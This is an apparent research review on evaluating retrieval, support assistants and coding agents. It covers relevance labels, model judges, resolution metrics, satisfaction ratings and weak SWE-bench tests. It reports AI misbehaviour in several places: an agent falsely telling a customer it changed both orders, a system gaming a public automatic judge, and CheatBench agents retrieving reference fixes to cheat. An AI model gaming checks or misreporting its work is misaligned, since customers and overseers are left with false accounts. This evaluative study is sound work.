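Labellers can also follow their guidelines correctly and still produce labels that misrepresent what users want. Around 2010, Bing judged its quality by nDCG, using labels from paid crowd workers. For the query "mahjong", the workers preferred the Wikipedia article, in line with Bing's guidelines, which favoured broad and reliable sources. Click data showed that searchers overwhelmingly wanted to play the game online. Thomas and colleagues say such examples were fairly easy to find, but it was hard to get people to accept a loss on nDCG because commitment to it went all the way up to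 the board.

### When a relevant document does not help

A relevant document is no use to a reader who already knows what it says or has just read the same thing elsewhere. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian et al., 2026) lists several other factors from earlier research that affect how useful a document is to a language model, including input length, the position of the relevant passage and conflicts with what the model learned in training.

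Irrelevant passages in the retrieved list also affect the accuracy of the model's answers. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six language models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages were either ones that rarely led the model to attempt an answer when given alone, or ones that nearly always did. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the second, more distracting kind, although relevance-based ranking metrics would score the two lists the same.

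A good retriever may supply more of these distractors, because the irrelevant passages it returns are close to the topic. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) compared lists that combined one useful document with either four random documents or four retrieved ones. When only one of the two lists led to a correct answer, it was the list with random documents about three times out of four. The list with retrieved documents always had the higher average relevance score. A higher average relevance score can therefore go with worse answers, though this doesn't mean that operators should add random documents.

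### How well labels predict results

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how closely retrieval scores followed the quality of a language model's output on five datasets covering question answering, fact-checking and dialogue. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures put cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For scores based on human labels, τ was only 0.01 to 0.22. Scores based on labels from a language model did no better, at −0.04 to 0.19. Their own method, eRAG, which labels each document by how well the model performs with that document alone, reached 0.30 to 0.64.

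Two features of the experiment probably made the human labels look worse than they are. The reader model had only 60 million parameters and received 50 passages at a time. The human labels also applied to whole Wikipedia articles, so every 100-word passage from a relevant article counted as relevant, even if it didn't contain the answer.

Trappolini and colleagues later got much higher figures, using models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and ten lists of five passages for each question. The rank correlation between nDCG and response quality ranged from 0.24 to 0.75 across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Scores based on eRAG correlated less strongly than nDCG in all 30, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.44. Precision, the share of passages that are relevant, correlated more strongly than nDCG in all 30, which suggests that discounting lower ranks has little value when a model reads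 the whole list.

However, this test favoured relevance labels. Trappolini and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the list contained a relevant passage, so the outcome partly depended on the label. They also scored the eRAG answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which they call a weak measure. The 2024 result still shows that labels can be a poor guide to outcomes, but its near-zero correlations do not apply to retrieval in general.

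How well nDCG predicts the outcome also depends on the kind of question. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 retrieval set-ups by how many of the required facts appeared, with proper citations, in the text a model wrote. The correlation between a topic's nDCG and the facts covered was about 0.3 for short questions, but between −0.02 and 0.14 for requests that called for a full report. For the reports, scores that counted the distinct facts in the retrieved documents, with less credit for repeats, had higher correlations of 0.26 to 0.56. A report needs many different facts, and nDCG can be high even when the relevant documents all contain the same one.

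The results change when scores are averaged over all topics, which is closer to how a company picks a retriever. For the reports, relevance-based nDCG had a correlation of 0.85 with the facts covered by a system that searched once, but only 0.23 for a system that kept searching to fill gaps. A search agent can partly make up for a weak retriever by rewording its query and searching again. The cold-store company's assistant is a search agent, so a gain in nDCG may produce few extra repairs, although it might save some searches. However, these correlations come from only 15 set-ups, and the retriever trained on opened documents did raise an agent's success rate, so better retrieval can still help.

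High correlations also need an explanation. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that one retrieval metric had a correlation close to 0.7 with people's ratings of the final answers, and concluded that retrieval quality alone could not plausibly explain it. The correlation may arise partly because some questions are easy for both the retriever and the model that answers.

When the retrieved item is something a computer can run, an operator can test whether it works instead of relying on a label. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for finding a suitable AI agent among nearly 10,000, and it defines relevance by running agents on the task. Even with the best text-based retriever, fewer than four in ten of the top-ranked agents counted as successes. The benchmark ran only 20 agents per task, so some of the agents it didn't run might also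 have succeeded. The cold-store company could test diagnostic scripts this way, but not manual chapters.

### Labels from model judges

Labelling by hand is slow, so many teams now use a model judge, a language model that scores documents, answers or conversations. One widely used tool, UMBRELA, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo et al., 2026) compared its labels with those of TREC assessors on five years of data. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.42 and 0.50. But the two sets of labels ranked all the submitted systems in very similar orders on one common metric, with a Kendall's τ of 0.85 to 0.95.

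*TRUE* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) found the same pattern with a judge that follows a written rubric. Agreement was only 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-level scale, and 0.35 to 0.46 when the levels were merged into two. With the larger of its two models, the rank correlation for systems scored by nDCG was at least 0.96. The correlation fell to about 0.34 on one dataset with a metric that depends only on where the first relevant result appears. Human assessors also disagree with each other, so a moderate κ alone does not make a judge unfit for use.

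System rankings can agree even when the labels are poor, because many errors cancel out over dozens of queries and because the systems in these tests vary greatly in quality. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline that kept an initial set of 256 human judgements and marked every other document irrelevant. Its agreement with the human labels was worse than chance, yet the rank correlation between systems still reached 0.70 on some metrics.

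A company choosing between two good retrievers needs finer distinctions than that. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites experiments in which τ dropped to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, compared with typical values of 0.8 or more across all systems. Anyone tracing a single failed repair needs the individual label to be right, and agreement on individual labels is much weaker.

Evaluation also becomes circular when similar models rank the documents and judge them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) illustrates this with BM25. If BM25's top ten results were defined as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, however bad those results were. The same thing happens less visibly when a company ranks its results with a language model and then asks that model whether the top ones are relevant.

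Meng and colleagues measured this favouritism using re-rankers, models that re-sort a retriever's top results. They turned eight re-rankers from three families into judges and had each one evaluate all eight. The judges generally rated their own re-ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. On the usual tests of agreement with people, they matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons. Good agreement with people therefore doesn't rule out favouritism towards a related system.

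People can exploit this deliberately. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes a system that other researchers built for a TREC evaluation whose automatic judging method was public. The system placed fifth under that method and 28th under human judges. In the paper's own experiments, model judges were more lenient than people and favoured rankers based on language models.

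Using a judge from a different model family helps. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that doing this and tying each judgement to the text of a source document protected its evaluation in a test for circularity. The problem may not disappear entirely, since Meng and colleagues also found preferences between families. Many of these studies used GPT-4o or older models, and current models may well agree with people more closely. But a retriever trained on a stronger judge's labels can still share that judge's blind spots, so the company should keep a set of human labels that neither model has seen.

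### Success by chance

A high success rate means little if a random choice would do nearly as well. Suppose the cold-store assistant has 50 diagnostic tools, 10 of them relevant to a given fault, and the retriever shows it 10. The company counts a success whenever at least one of those shown is relevant. A random selection would miss all the relevant tools with probability

40/50 × 39/49 × … × 31/41 = 0.083,

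so it would succeed about 92% of the time. A retriever with a reported success rate of 95% has barely improved on that.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure called Bits-over-Random that makes this comparison explicit:

Bits-over-Random = log₂(observed success rate / random success rate)

For N items, R of them relevant and K retrieved, the random success rate is 1 − C(N − R, K)/C(N, K), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each additional bit doubles the ratio of the retriever's success rate to the random success rate. The retriever with 95% success scores 0.05 bits, and a perfect one would score only 0.12. If there were 10,000 passages instead of 50 tools, still with 10 relevant and 10 retrieved, random choice would succeed about 1% of the time and a perfect retriever would score 6.65 bits.

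As a rule of thumb, Repantis and colleagues calculate K × R/N, the average number of relevant items in a random selection. When this number reaches 3 to 5, random selection succeeds 95% to 99% of the time. In one of their tests, on 11,314 newsgroup messages, each query had about 572 relevant messages. With 100 messages retrieved, two quite different retrievers both reached 100% success and scored 0.01 bits. Retrieving 100 messages instead of 10 also lowered a language model's accuracy on a classification task, from 66% to 50% with one retriever and from 68% to 58% with the other. They used only 50 queries for each condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

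Bits-over-Random is better for finding tests that are too easy than for comparing retrievers. On a large web collection, BM25 found 85.7% of the relevant passages in its top 1,000 results and a newer retriever found 98.7%, so BM25 missed about one in seven and the newer retriever about one in 77. That could matter a great deal to a user, but the difference is only 0.20 bits, which Repantis and colleagues take to mean that the two are almost equally selective. When two retrievers are compared on the same test, the random baseline cancels out, so the measure adds nothing to the success rates.

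For the cold-store assistant, a stricter definition of success would help more. If only one of the 50 tools can diagnose the fault, a random selection of ten includes it 20% of the time. A success rate of 95% would then be far better than chance.

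## Task resolution and user satisfaction

Relevance labels apply to single passages, but a company that runs a support assistant usually wants to know whether the whole conversation solved the customer's problem. The assistant searches the help pages, perhaps looks up the customer's account, and replies. Many customers leave without saying whether the answer worked, so the software has to infer whether it did.

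### How an assistant counts a resolution

The clearest sign that a problem is solved is the customer's confirmation, although a polite "OK, thanks" may come before the customer has tried the advice. Silence is easier to collect, but people go silent both when they have what they need and when they give up. A company can also easily count the conversations that never reach staff, but it can just as easily raise that number by hiding the button that calls for a person. Checking whether the customer makes contact again within, say, seven days catches some of the people who gave up. It misses those who went to a competitor and wrongly flags those who came back with a new question.

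Sometimes the company can check its own records instead. If a customer asked for a refund, the payment system shows whether the money went out. This works best when the outcome is itself a change in a database. The cold-store company's records could show that an engineer changed a timer, but they could show that the restarts stopped only if its controllers report every restart.

Commercial assistants combine several of these signs. Intercom counts a conversation with its assistant, Fin, as resolved when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Twenty-four hours without a reply to an answer is enough. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution, and according to its documentation, this includes cases where a frustrated customer leaves. It doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, or if Fin's last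 message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but doesn't promise to do so if the customer starts a new conversation or telephones.

Zendesk, which sells a competing assistant, waits for 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer. A model judge then classifies, from the text, whether the assistant satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges for requests that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar rule, which requires no transfer to staff, no new work item, a complete answer, and a model's judgement that the matter is resolved. Atlassian doesn't charge for resolutions yet but plans to.

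A model judge can detect that an answer missed the question, but it can't determine from the text alone whether the user's problem was resolved, for example whether a customer's refund arrived.

The reported rate may also differ from the billed one. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the resolution rate on its dashboards included only verified resolutions until 18 May 2026, when it began to include contained ones too. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 150 contained, the rate goes from 40% to 55% with no change in the service. Zendesk warned its customers that the figure might rise and is recalculating up to two years of past data, but anyone who compares the new dashboard with a figure saved before the change would still see a false improvement.

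When a system treats silence as resolution, it can count a staff backlog as success. Under Zendesk's 2024 rules, certain automatic replies counted as resolutions if neither the customer nor the staff added a reply within 72 hours. A customer commenting on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions* pointed out that staff can take longer than that to reply in busy seasons. The customer checked 100 real tickets and found that about 30% had not been resolved automatically. This is one person's count, and Zendesk has since stopped charging for one type of automatic reply.

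### Charging per resolution

More vendors are charging per resolution. HubSpot, for example, moved its support assistant to $0.50 per resolved conversation in April 2026. This pricing appeals to buyers because they don't pay for failed attempts. It also means a vendor earns more when it improves its assistant.

The vendor has a conflict of interest because it earns more whenever the count of resolutions rises, and it also defines a resolution and builds the assistant. Intercom earns nothing from a conversation if a dissatisfied customer asks Fin for a person, but it earns $0.99 if the customer gives up. The business that bought the assistant has little immediate reason to object, because a conversation with staff would probably have cost it more. The customer is left with the unsolved problem and has no say in the contract.

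Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* warns that a bot without true resolution means "scaling false success quickly", though Zendesk is promoting its own definition of resolution. Vendors' incentive to count false successes as resolutions doesn't show that any of them do so, and a vendor whose assistant drives customers away should eventually lose the contract. But that feedback is slow, while the resolution count is available every day.

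### Two versions, one misleading count

Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant on 1,000 randomly assigned conversations each. Version B makes staff harder to reach.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as resolved | 500 | 620 |
| Really resolved | 450 | 430 |
| Counted but not resolved | 50 | 190 |
| Share of the count that is wrong | 10% | 31% |
| Fee at $0.99 each | $495 | $614 |
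| Fee per real resolution | $1.10 | $1.43 |

The dashboard shows B ahead by 120 resolutions, but B actually resolves 20 fewer problems than A, and the total harm is larger. If everyone whom the software doesn't count as resolved reaches staff, and staff solve nine in ten of these problems, they solve 450 under A and 342 under B. The totals are then 900 solved problems for A's customers and 772 for B's.

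The obvious follow-up check is repeat contact. Suppose that 60% of people whose problem is unsolved come back within a week, and that 10% of the others come back about something else. Among the conversations counted as resolved, repeat contact is 15% for A and 25% for B, which shows that a larger share of B's left the problem unsolved. This check requires the company to match customers across telephone, email and new chats. If it looks only for returns to the same conversation, it may find very few for either version.

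However, a version that makes staff hard to reach may also discourage customers from coming back. If only 20% of B's unhelped customers return, its repeat contact falls to 13%, and B looks better than A on both measures.

Auditing a sample of the counted resolutions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the customer's persistence. Checking accounts or calling customers should show that about 10% of A's counted resolutions and 31% of B's are unsolved, a gap that samples of 100 would usually reveal. If the company trains its retriever on conversations counted as resolved, B's would include 190 in which the retrieved passages are wrongly treated as helpful.

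### Repeat contact in live tests

A rising closing rate can be real. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe an eight-day randomised test at T-Tech on support for a referral programme. It compared an older scripted bot with a language-model agent that looks up rules and customer records, with more than 17,000 conversations for each. The share closed without staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. The researchers monitored repeat contact separately because "closure does not necessarily mean resolution", and it fell:

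| | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without staff | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

If returning were easy, version B would produce the opposite result. There is also little sign that the agent made customers give up, since they asked for a person about as often as before (11.7% of conversations, compared with 11.8%). Trained assessors measured the error rates, so those rates don't depend on customers returning.

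Still, the 80.8% measures how many conversations closed without staff, not how many were resolved. If the repeat-contact figures cover all conversations, at least 20.6% of the new agent's conversations closed without staff and were followed by another contact within five days. This minimum subtracts the 19.2% that staff handled from the 39.8% with repeat contact, which assumes that every customer who reached staff came back. Some of the returning customers will have had a different question.

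In an earlier trial by the same team, the closing rate was a poor guide to the difference between two good versions. Two agents trained in different ways closed 82.2% and 84.4% of conversations without staff, but assessors found critical errors in 3.1% of the first agent's conversations and 0.9% of the second's.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an August 2024 experiment with 647 service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Some workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, while the rest answered every chat themselves. Customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale for requests suited to the agent, but the share of customers who made contact again about the same issue within seven days didn't change significantly.

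Ratings and repeat contact diverged more in chats that the agent finished alone. Customers rated these chats 0.86 points lower than similar chats with people, but repeat contact was no different. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent resolved problems about as well as people did, but that customers disliked how it communicated. The two measures agreed when customers were already frustrated by the time a worker took over. In those chats, ratings fell by 0.93 points and repeat contact rose by six percentage points.

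Repeat contact is also common in normal service. Across the Alibaba experiment, where people handled the great majority of chats, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue. A company should therefore compare its repeat-contact rate with that of a control group, because a rate that looks alarming may be normal for that type of request.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

Companies often ask customers to rate a conversation as it ends, and many developers do something similar before releasing an agent. One language model plays the customer, another scores the conversation, and the developers release the version with the higher score. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested how well this procedure picks agents that complete the task.

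One study ran 25 agents, built on models from six providers, through about 3,700 conversations on τ²-bench, where a simulated customer asks a retailer or an airline for help and the agent can look up and change entries in a test database. The benchmark measures success mainly by comparing the final database with the state the task required. Ordinary code makes every check for the airline tasks. For the retail tasks, a language model also checks certain statements, but this check changed the result in only 4.5% of the cases where it applied.

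Three people read 150 conversations and rated them from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see, did not know which conversations had succeeded, and were asked to rate how the service felt. Their ratings agreed well. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, with a score of at least 5 (57.5%), compared with 86 of all 150 (57.3%). Knowing that the panel was satisfied therefore gave no information about whether the agent had done the task. Ratings for clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness were no more informative.

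In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple V-neck. The agent reported that it had changed both orders, although one was unchanged. The customer left content, and the panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7. A real customer would probably have discovered the error when the wrong shirt arrived, long after any survey at the end of the chat.

The panel's conversations, which produced the 57.5% figure, apparently came from a separate experiment with 12 configurations of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, not from the 25 agents. The researchers had deliberately weakened four of the configurations, for instance by cutting them off after a few steps, so the figure is a poor guide to how often agents in service fail. With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true share of failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. But across all 150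 conversations, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, which is evidence against a useful positive relationship in this sample. The configuration that stopped after six steps completed none of its tasks and still received the second-highest average rating of the 12.

*GAUGE* includes a second setting, mathematics tutoring, which uses people's ratings and answer correctness from an existing dataset. Of 31 sessions rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 had reached a wrong answer. That is worrying for a tutor, but without the failure rate across all sessions, it doesn't show that ratings were uninformative there.

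Bodhwani and colleagues also compared two kinds of model judge. A "shopper" judge saw only the visible messages and rated how the conversation felt. An "auditor" judge saw the task and the agent's tool calls (its database searches and changes), and scored whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request. Across the 25 agents, 40.2% of conversations failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations the shopper approved and 20.0% among those the auditor approved.

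Access to the evidence evidently helped, but not reliably. Among the panel's 150 conversations, 47.6% of those the auditor approved had failed, only about ten points below the overall failure rate. The auditor gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though it had access to the tool calls.

### Calibrate, then trust

The auditor ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the database check, with a rank correlation of 0.94. As with model judges of relevance, much of this agreement comes from the wide range in the agents' success rates, from 28% to 87%. When two agents were at least ten percentage points apart, the auditor ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When they were closer, it did so in 27 of 87 pairs (31%).

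The 31% matters most to a team choosing its next release, but it is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 11.6% to 50%, and the upper end is what a coin toss would give. Some of the 27 may not be the judge's mistakes. Most of the agents' success rates had a standard error of three or four points, so the database check could itself put two close agents in the wrong order.

Averaging four judges didn't help. The average also gave the wrong order for 27 of the 87 close pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Letting the judge decline to choose when the scores were too close reduced its error rate to 14.8%, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

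Bodhwani and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. One adjustment for different types of customer raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit it, but gave only 0.68 on customer types it hadn't seen. They therefore recommend finding out where the judge works and using it only there. They call the procedure "calibrate-then-trust":

1. Run the candidates on a representative set of tasks whose outcome a program can check.
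2. Compare the judge's ranking with the checked outcomes to learn how large a difference must be before the judge is dependable.
3. Use the judge for differences of that size, and run a free test on every change for whether conversations reach a normal end.
4. Repeat the check when the judge, the simulated customer or the range of candidates changes, or when the candidates are nearly equal.

The free test in the third step catches agents that stop in the middle of a task. On the crippled configurations, it tracked success slightly better than the judge, which cost $0.60 per decision. But the 25 ordinary agents stopped mid-task in only 3.5% of their 1,485 failures. The other failed runs ended normally with the task undone or done wrongly, and the free test would have passed all of those runs.

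The procedure requires tasks with a checkable outcome. A retailer can build a copy of its order database, but the cold-store company would have to reproduce old faults on a test controller, which is much more work.

### Satisfaction as a goal of its own

One reply to *GAUGE* is that satisfaction is worth measuring even if it doesn't predict success. Customers want to be treated with respect and not have to repeat themselves, and a company may lose them otherwise. Bodhwani and colleagues accept this and recommend that a release test cover both experience and task success. The Alibaba experiment supports them, since a team that measured only repeat contact would have missed that customers disliked the new service.

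It is a mistake for a company to treat a satisfaction score as a resolution rate. At T-Tech, the share of reviewed conversations with an error fell from 25.9% to 9.3%, yet average satisfaction went from 4.45 to 4.38, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Users rated only about one in ten conversations at T-Tech and 17% at Alibaba, and those who give ratings may not be typical.

Ratings also depend on who the customer is and what they hoped to hear. In *GAUGE*, agents were equally successful with anxious and sceptical simulated customers, but satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7 between the two groups. A correct refusal can earn a lower rating than an improper refund. Asking customers a week later would at least give them time to find out whether the answer worked, although fewer would probably reply.

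Raising satisfaction can also mean automating less. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five assistants at Nubank, a large digital bank. They note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to staff, which lowers the share handled automatically. If the company rates the assistant and the staff separately, the assistant looks better partly because it keeps the easy cases.

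Both measures can still rise when the assistant becomes more capable. Nubank's first card-delivery assistant could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer. Later versions could track a delivery and send a replacement card. In live tests, the best version gained 37 percentage points on a customer-satisfaction measure and 29 points on the share of requests resolved without staff. Versions that failed fewer of the bank's offline tests also did better on both live measures.

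This is evidence that offline judges can predict results with real customers, but it doesn't contradict *GAUGE*. Nubank's judges looked for specific faults, such as a failure to reissue a card, so they were closer to the auditor than to the shopper. The versions also differed widely in what they could do, and neither live measure shows whether the card arrived. Offline and live results disagreed when Stoianov and colleagues tested an agent trained to imitate the content and style of staff replies. An offline judge preferred its answers in 74.2% of decided comparisons with the eventual winner, but in live use it closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, compared with 84.4% for the winner.

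### Simulated customers

The customers in *GAUGE* were language models, so nobody on the panel was rating help with their own problem. Success rates also depended on how the customers were simulated. In a matched test, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the customer lowered the same agents' success rate from 32% to 21%. Giving the customers varied personalities, including a rude one and a distracted one, cut success on retail tasks from 47% to 27%. The ranking of the 25 agents hardly changed when GPT-5.4 played the customer, so simulated customers seem more useful for ranking very different agents than for estimating how often any of them will succeed.

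*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Even with real users, the benchmark's rule-based success score was unrelated to the quality they perceived, so the gap in *GAUGE* is less likely to come only from its artificial customers. The simulators made the tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates, and gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction.

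*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises a study by Seshadri and colleagues with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers understated agents' success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix both errors. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A team whose two versions differ by less than that needs to test both with real customers and check afterwards whether the problems stayed solved.

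## Software tests and answer keys

A program can check some results without a human grader. It can run a project's tests on a coding agent's change, or compare a short answer with a stored correct one. Builders like these checks because they are cheap and don't depend on a grader's mood. They are also fast enough to score every attempt in a training run, so researchers often use them as outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final result passed.

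A pass is much weaker evidence about the retrieved material. The cold-store company's tests passed because none of them ran the nightly job against weeks of undeleted logs. Even if the repair had been sound, the pass wouldn't have shown that the watchdog chapter helped, because the assistant might have suggested a longer timer without reading it. Anyone who credits a pass to the retrieved passages assumes that the result is right and that the passages contributed to it.

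### Wrong patches that pass

Most of the evidence on wrong results comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and change requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the hidden tests that grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others already pass and should keep passing, to show that the patch has broken nothing else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers reviewed for fairness. Because an agent has to search the project for the code to change, the pass rate also looks like a measure of code retrieval.

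*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies that bear on what passing tests proves about a patch. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it may cover only one example of what the bug report asked for. A test can also run a changed line without checking what the line produces. In one older PHP benchmark, the patched interpreter was itself used to help judge its test results.

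Several teams have measured how often wrong patches pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two early studies, which put the share at 12.75% and 7.8%. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests, found 36 SWE-bench tasks whose original tests were too weak, and rechecked the patches that had passed those tasks. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues gave all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, then had a language model write new tests to try to break each passing patch. A new test counted only if the patch failed it and the developers' own fix passed it. The success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%.

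| Work | Patches examined | Passed but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *What's in a Benchmark?*, on one GPT-4 agent | 251 patches | 12.75% |
| *What's in a Benchmark?*, on three systems | Passing patches, Verified | 7.8% |
| *UTBoost* | 599 passing patches on 23 weakly tested tasks, Lite subset | 28.4% |
| *UTBoost* | 584 passing patches on 26 weakly tested tasks, Verified | 15.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425 passing patches, Verified | 31.5% |

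Ma and colleagues report that their attack overturned 26.8% of passing patches, but that figure is the difference between two percentages of all 500 tasks. The attack overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%.

The rates don't show that newer models write worse patches, because the *UTBoost* figures cover only tasks with weak tests, and Ma and colleagues searched for errors much more thoroughly than the early studies did. Wu and colleagues decline to pool such rates for similar reasons.

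Some of the 134 patches may also be acceptable, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix on some input and still fix the reported problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 Verified tasks, and a manual check found that for 53 of them the new tests required something specific to the developers' fix. After correcting those tests, the study examined 100 patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. It attributed 47% to faulty logic and 35% to incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others. The cold-store engineer's longer timer would count as an incomplete fix.

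Wu and colleagues cite a study of two older repair programs in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A program that stopped at an early passing patch found fewer correct repairs when it searched more widely.

### Better tests need a better understanding of the task

One possible remedy is to have the agent write stricter checks for itself. Ma and colleagues tried a demanding version, in which the agent wrote a formal specification of the correct behaviour and a program verified its code against it. The success rate on the hidden tests stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%, about the same as without the specification. When they supplied a correct specification instead, the success rate averaged 95.1%.

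Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote from the report passed an audit. The most common problem was that they left out part of the required behaviour. An agent that misreads a fault will probably repeat the mistake in its checks. The cold-store assistant, for example, would have tested that the timer now allowed sixty seconds.

In the same experiment, telling the agent exactly which functions and files to change raised its success rate from 85.0% to only 88.2%. This benchmark therefore leaves little room to measure differences between code retrievers, at least with a model this strong. The agent can already find most of the code it needs by searching repeatedly, or it may remember the code.

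### The decline of the SWE-bench family

Models have memorised a good deal of SWE-bench. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a one-line hint about a Django bug, the model reproduced the developers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced fixes from memory. The tasks come from public projects, and all three models had evidently been trained on some of the tasks. An agent that has memorised a fix can pass the tests no matter what the retriever returns.

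The tests also fail good patches. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That share applies only to these hard tasks, not to the whole benchmark. One task's tests import a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. A team that trains a retriever on test results would treat the passages that led to such a patch as useless, even though the patch was correct.

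OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while OpenAI's review with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of tasks that are unsolvable as written at 15% to 24%.

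Meanwhile, the best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, and those passes must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and others may come from memory or a lucky guess at an unstated requirement.

Companies still publish scores despite these doubts. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes about memorisation to their results in 2026. Some launches also feature internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check. Ganhotra wants every score to come with an audit trail covering what reviewers found, any unstated requirements in the tests and how the makers checked for leaks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published the findings of its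 Pro audit but not the labels for individual tasks, so other teams can't simply drop the broken ones.

Newer benchmarks try to avoid these faults. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 tasks written by practising engineers and keeps 76 of them private. Nearly half the tasks come with extra patches for testing the grader, which should accept the valid alternatives and reject the lazy or adversarial patches. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that is not statistically significant. Pigott chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores don't estimate success on everyday work. The method of testing the grader is still worth copying, and the cold-store company could check its own tests by running them on repairs it already knows failed.

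### Agents that look for the answer

Stronger tests don't help if an agent finds the reference solution and submits it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents assignments that called for independent work but left a way to cheat. In the software tasks, the project's version history contained the developers' fix, and an agent that went looking for the fix was counted as cheating. Noticing a clue did not count as cheating in any category.

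Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate across ten kinds of assignment, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had rates of 0%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 68%. A software task counted against an agent if any recorded attempt at it involved cheating, so these figures are higher than per-attempt rates would be.

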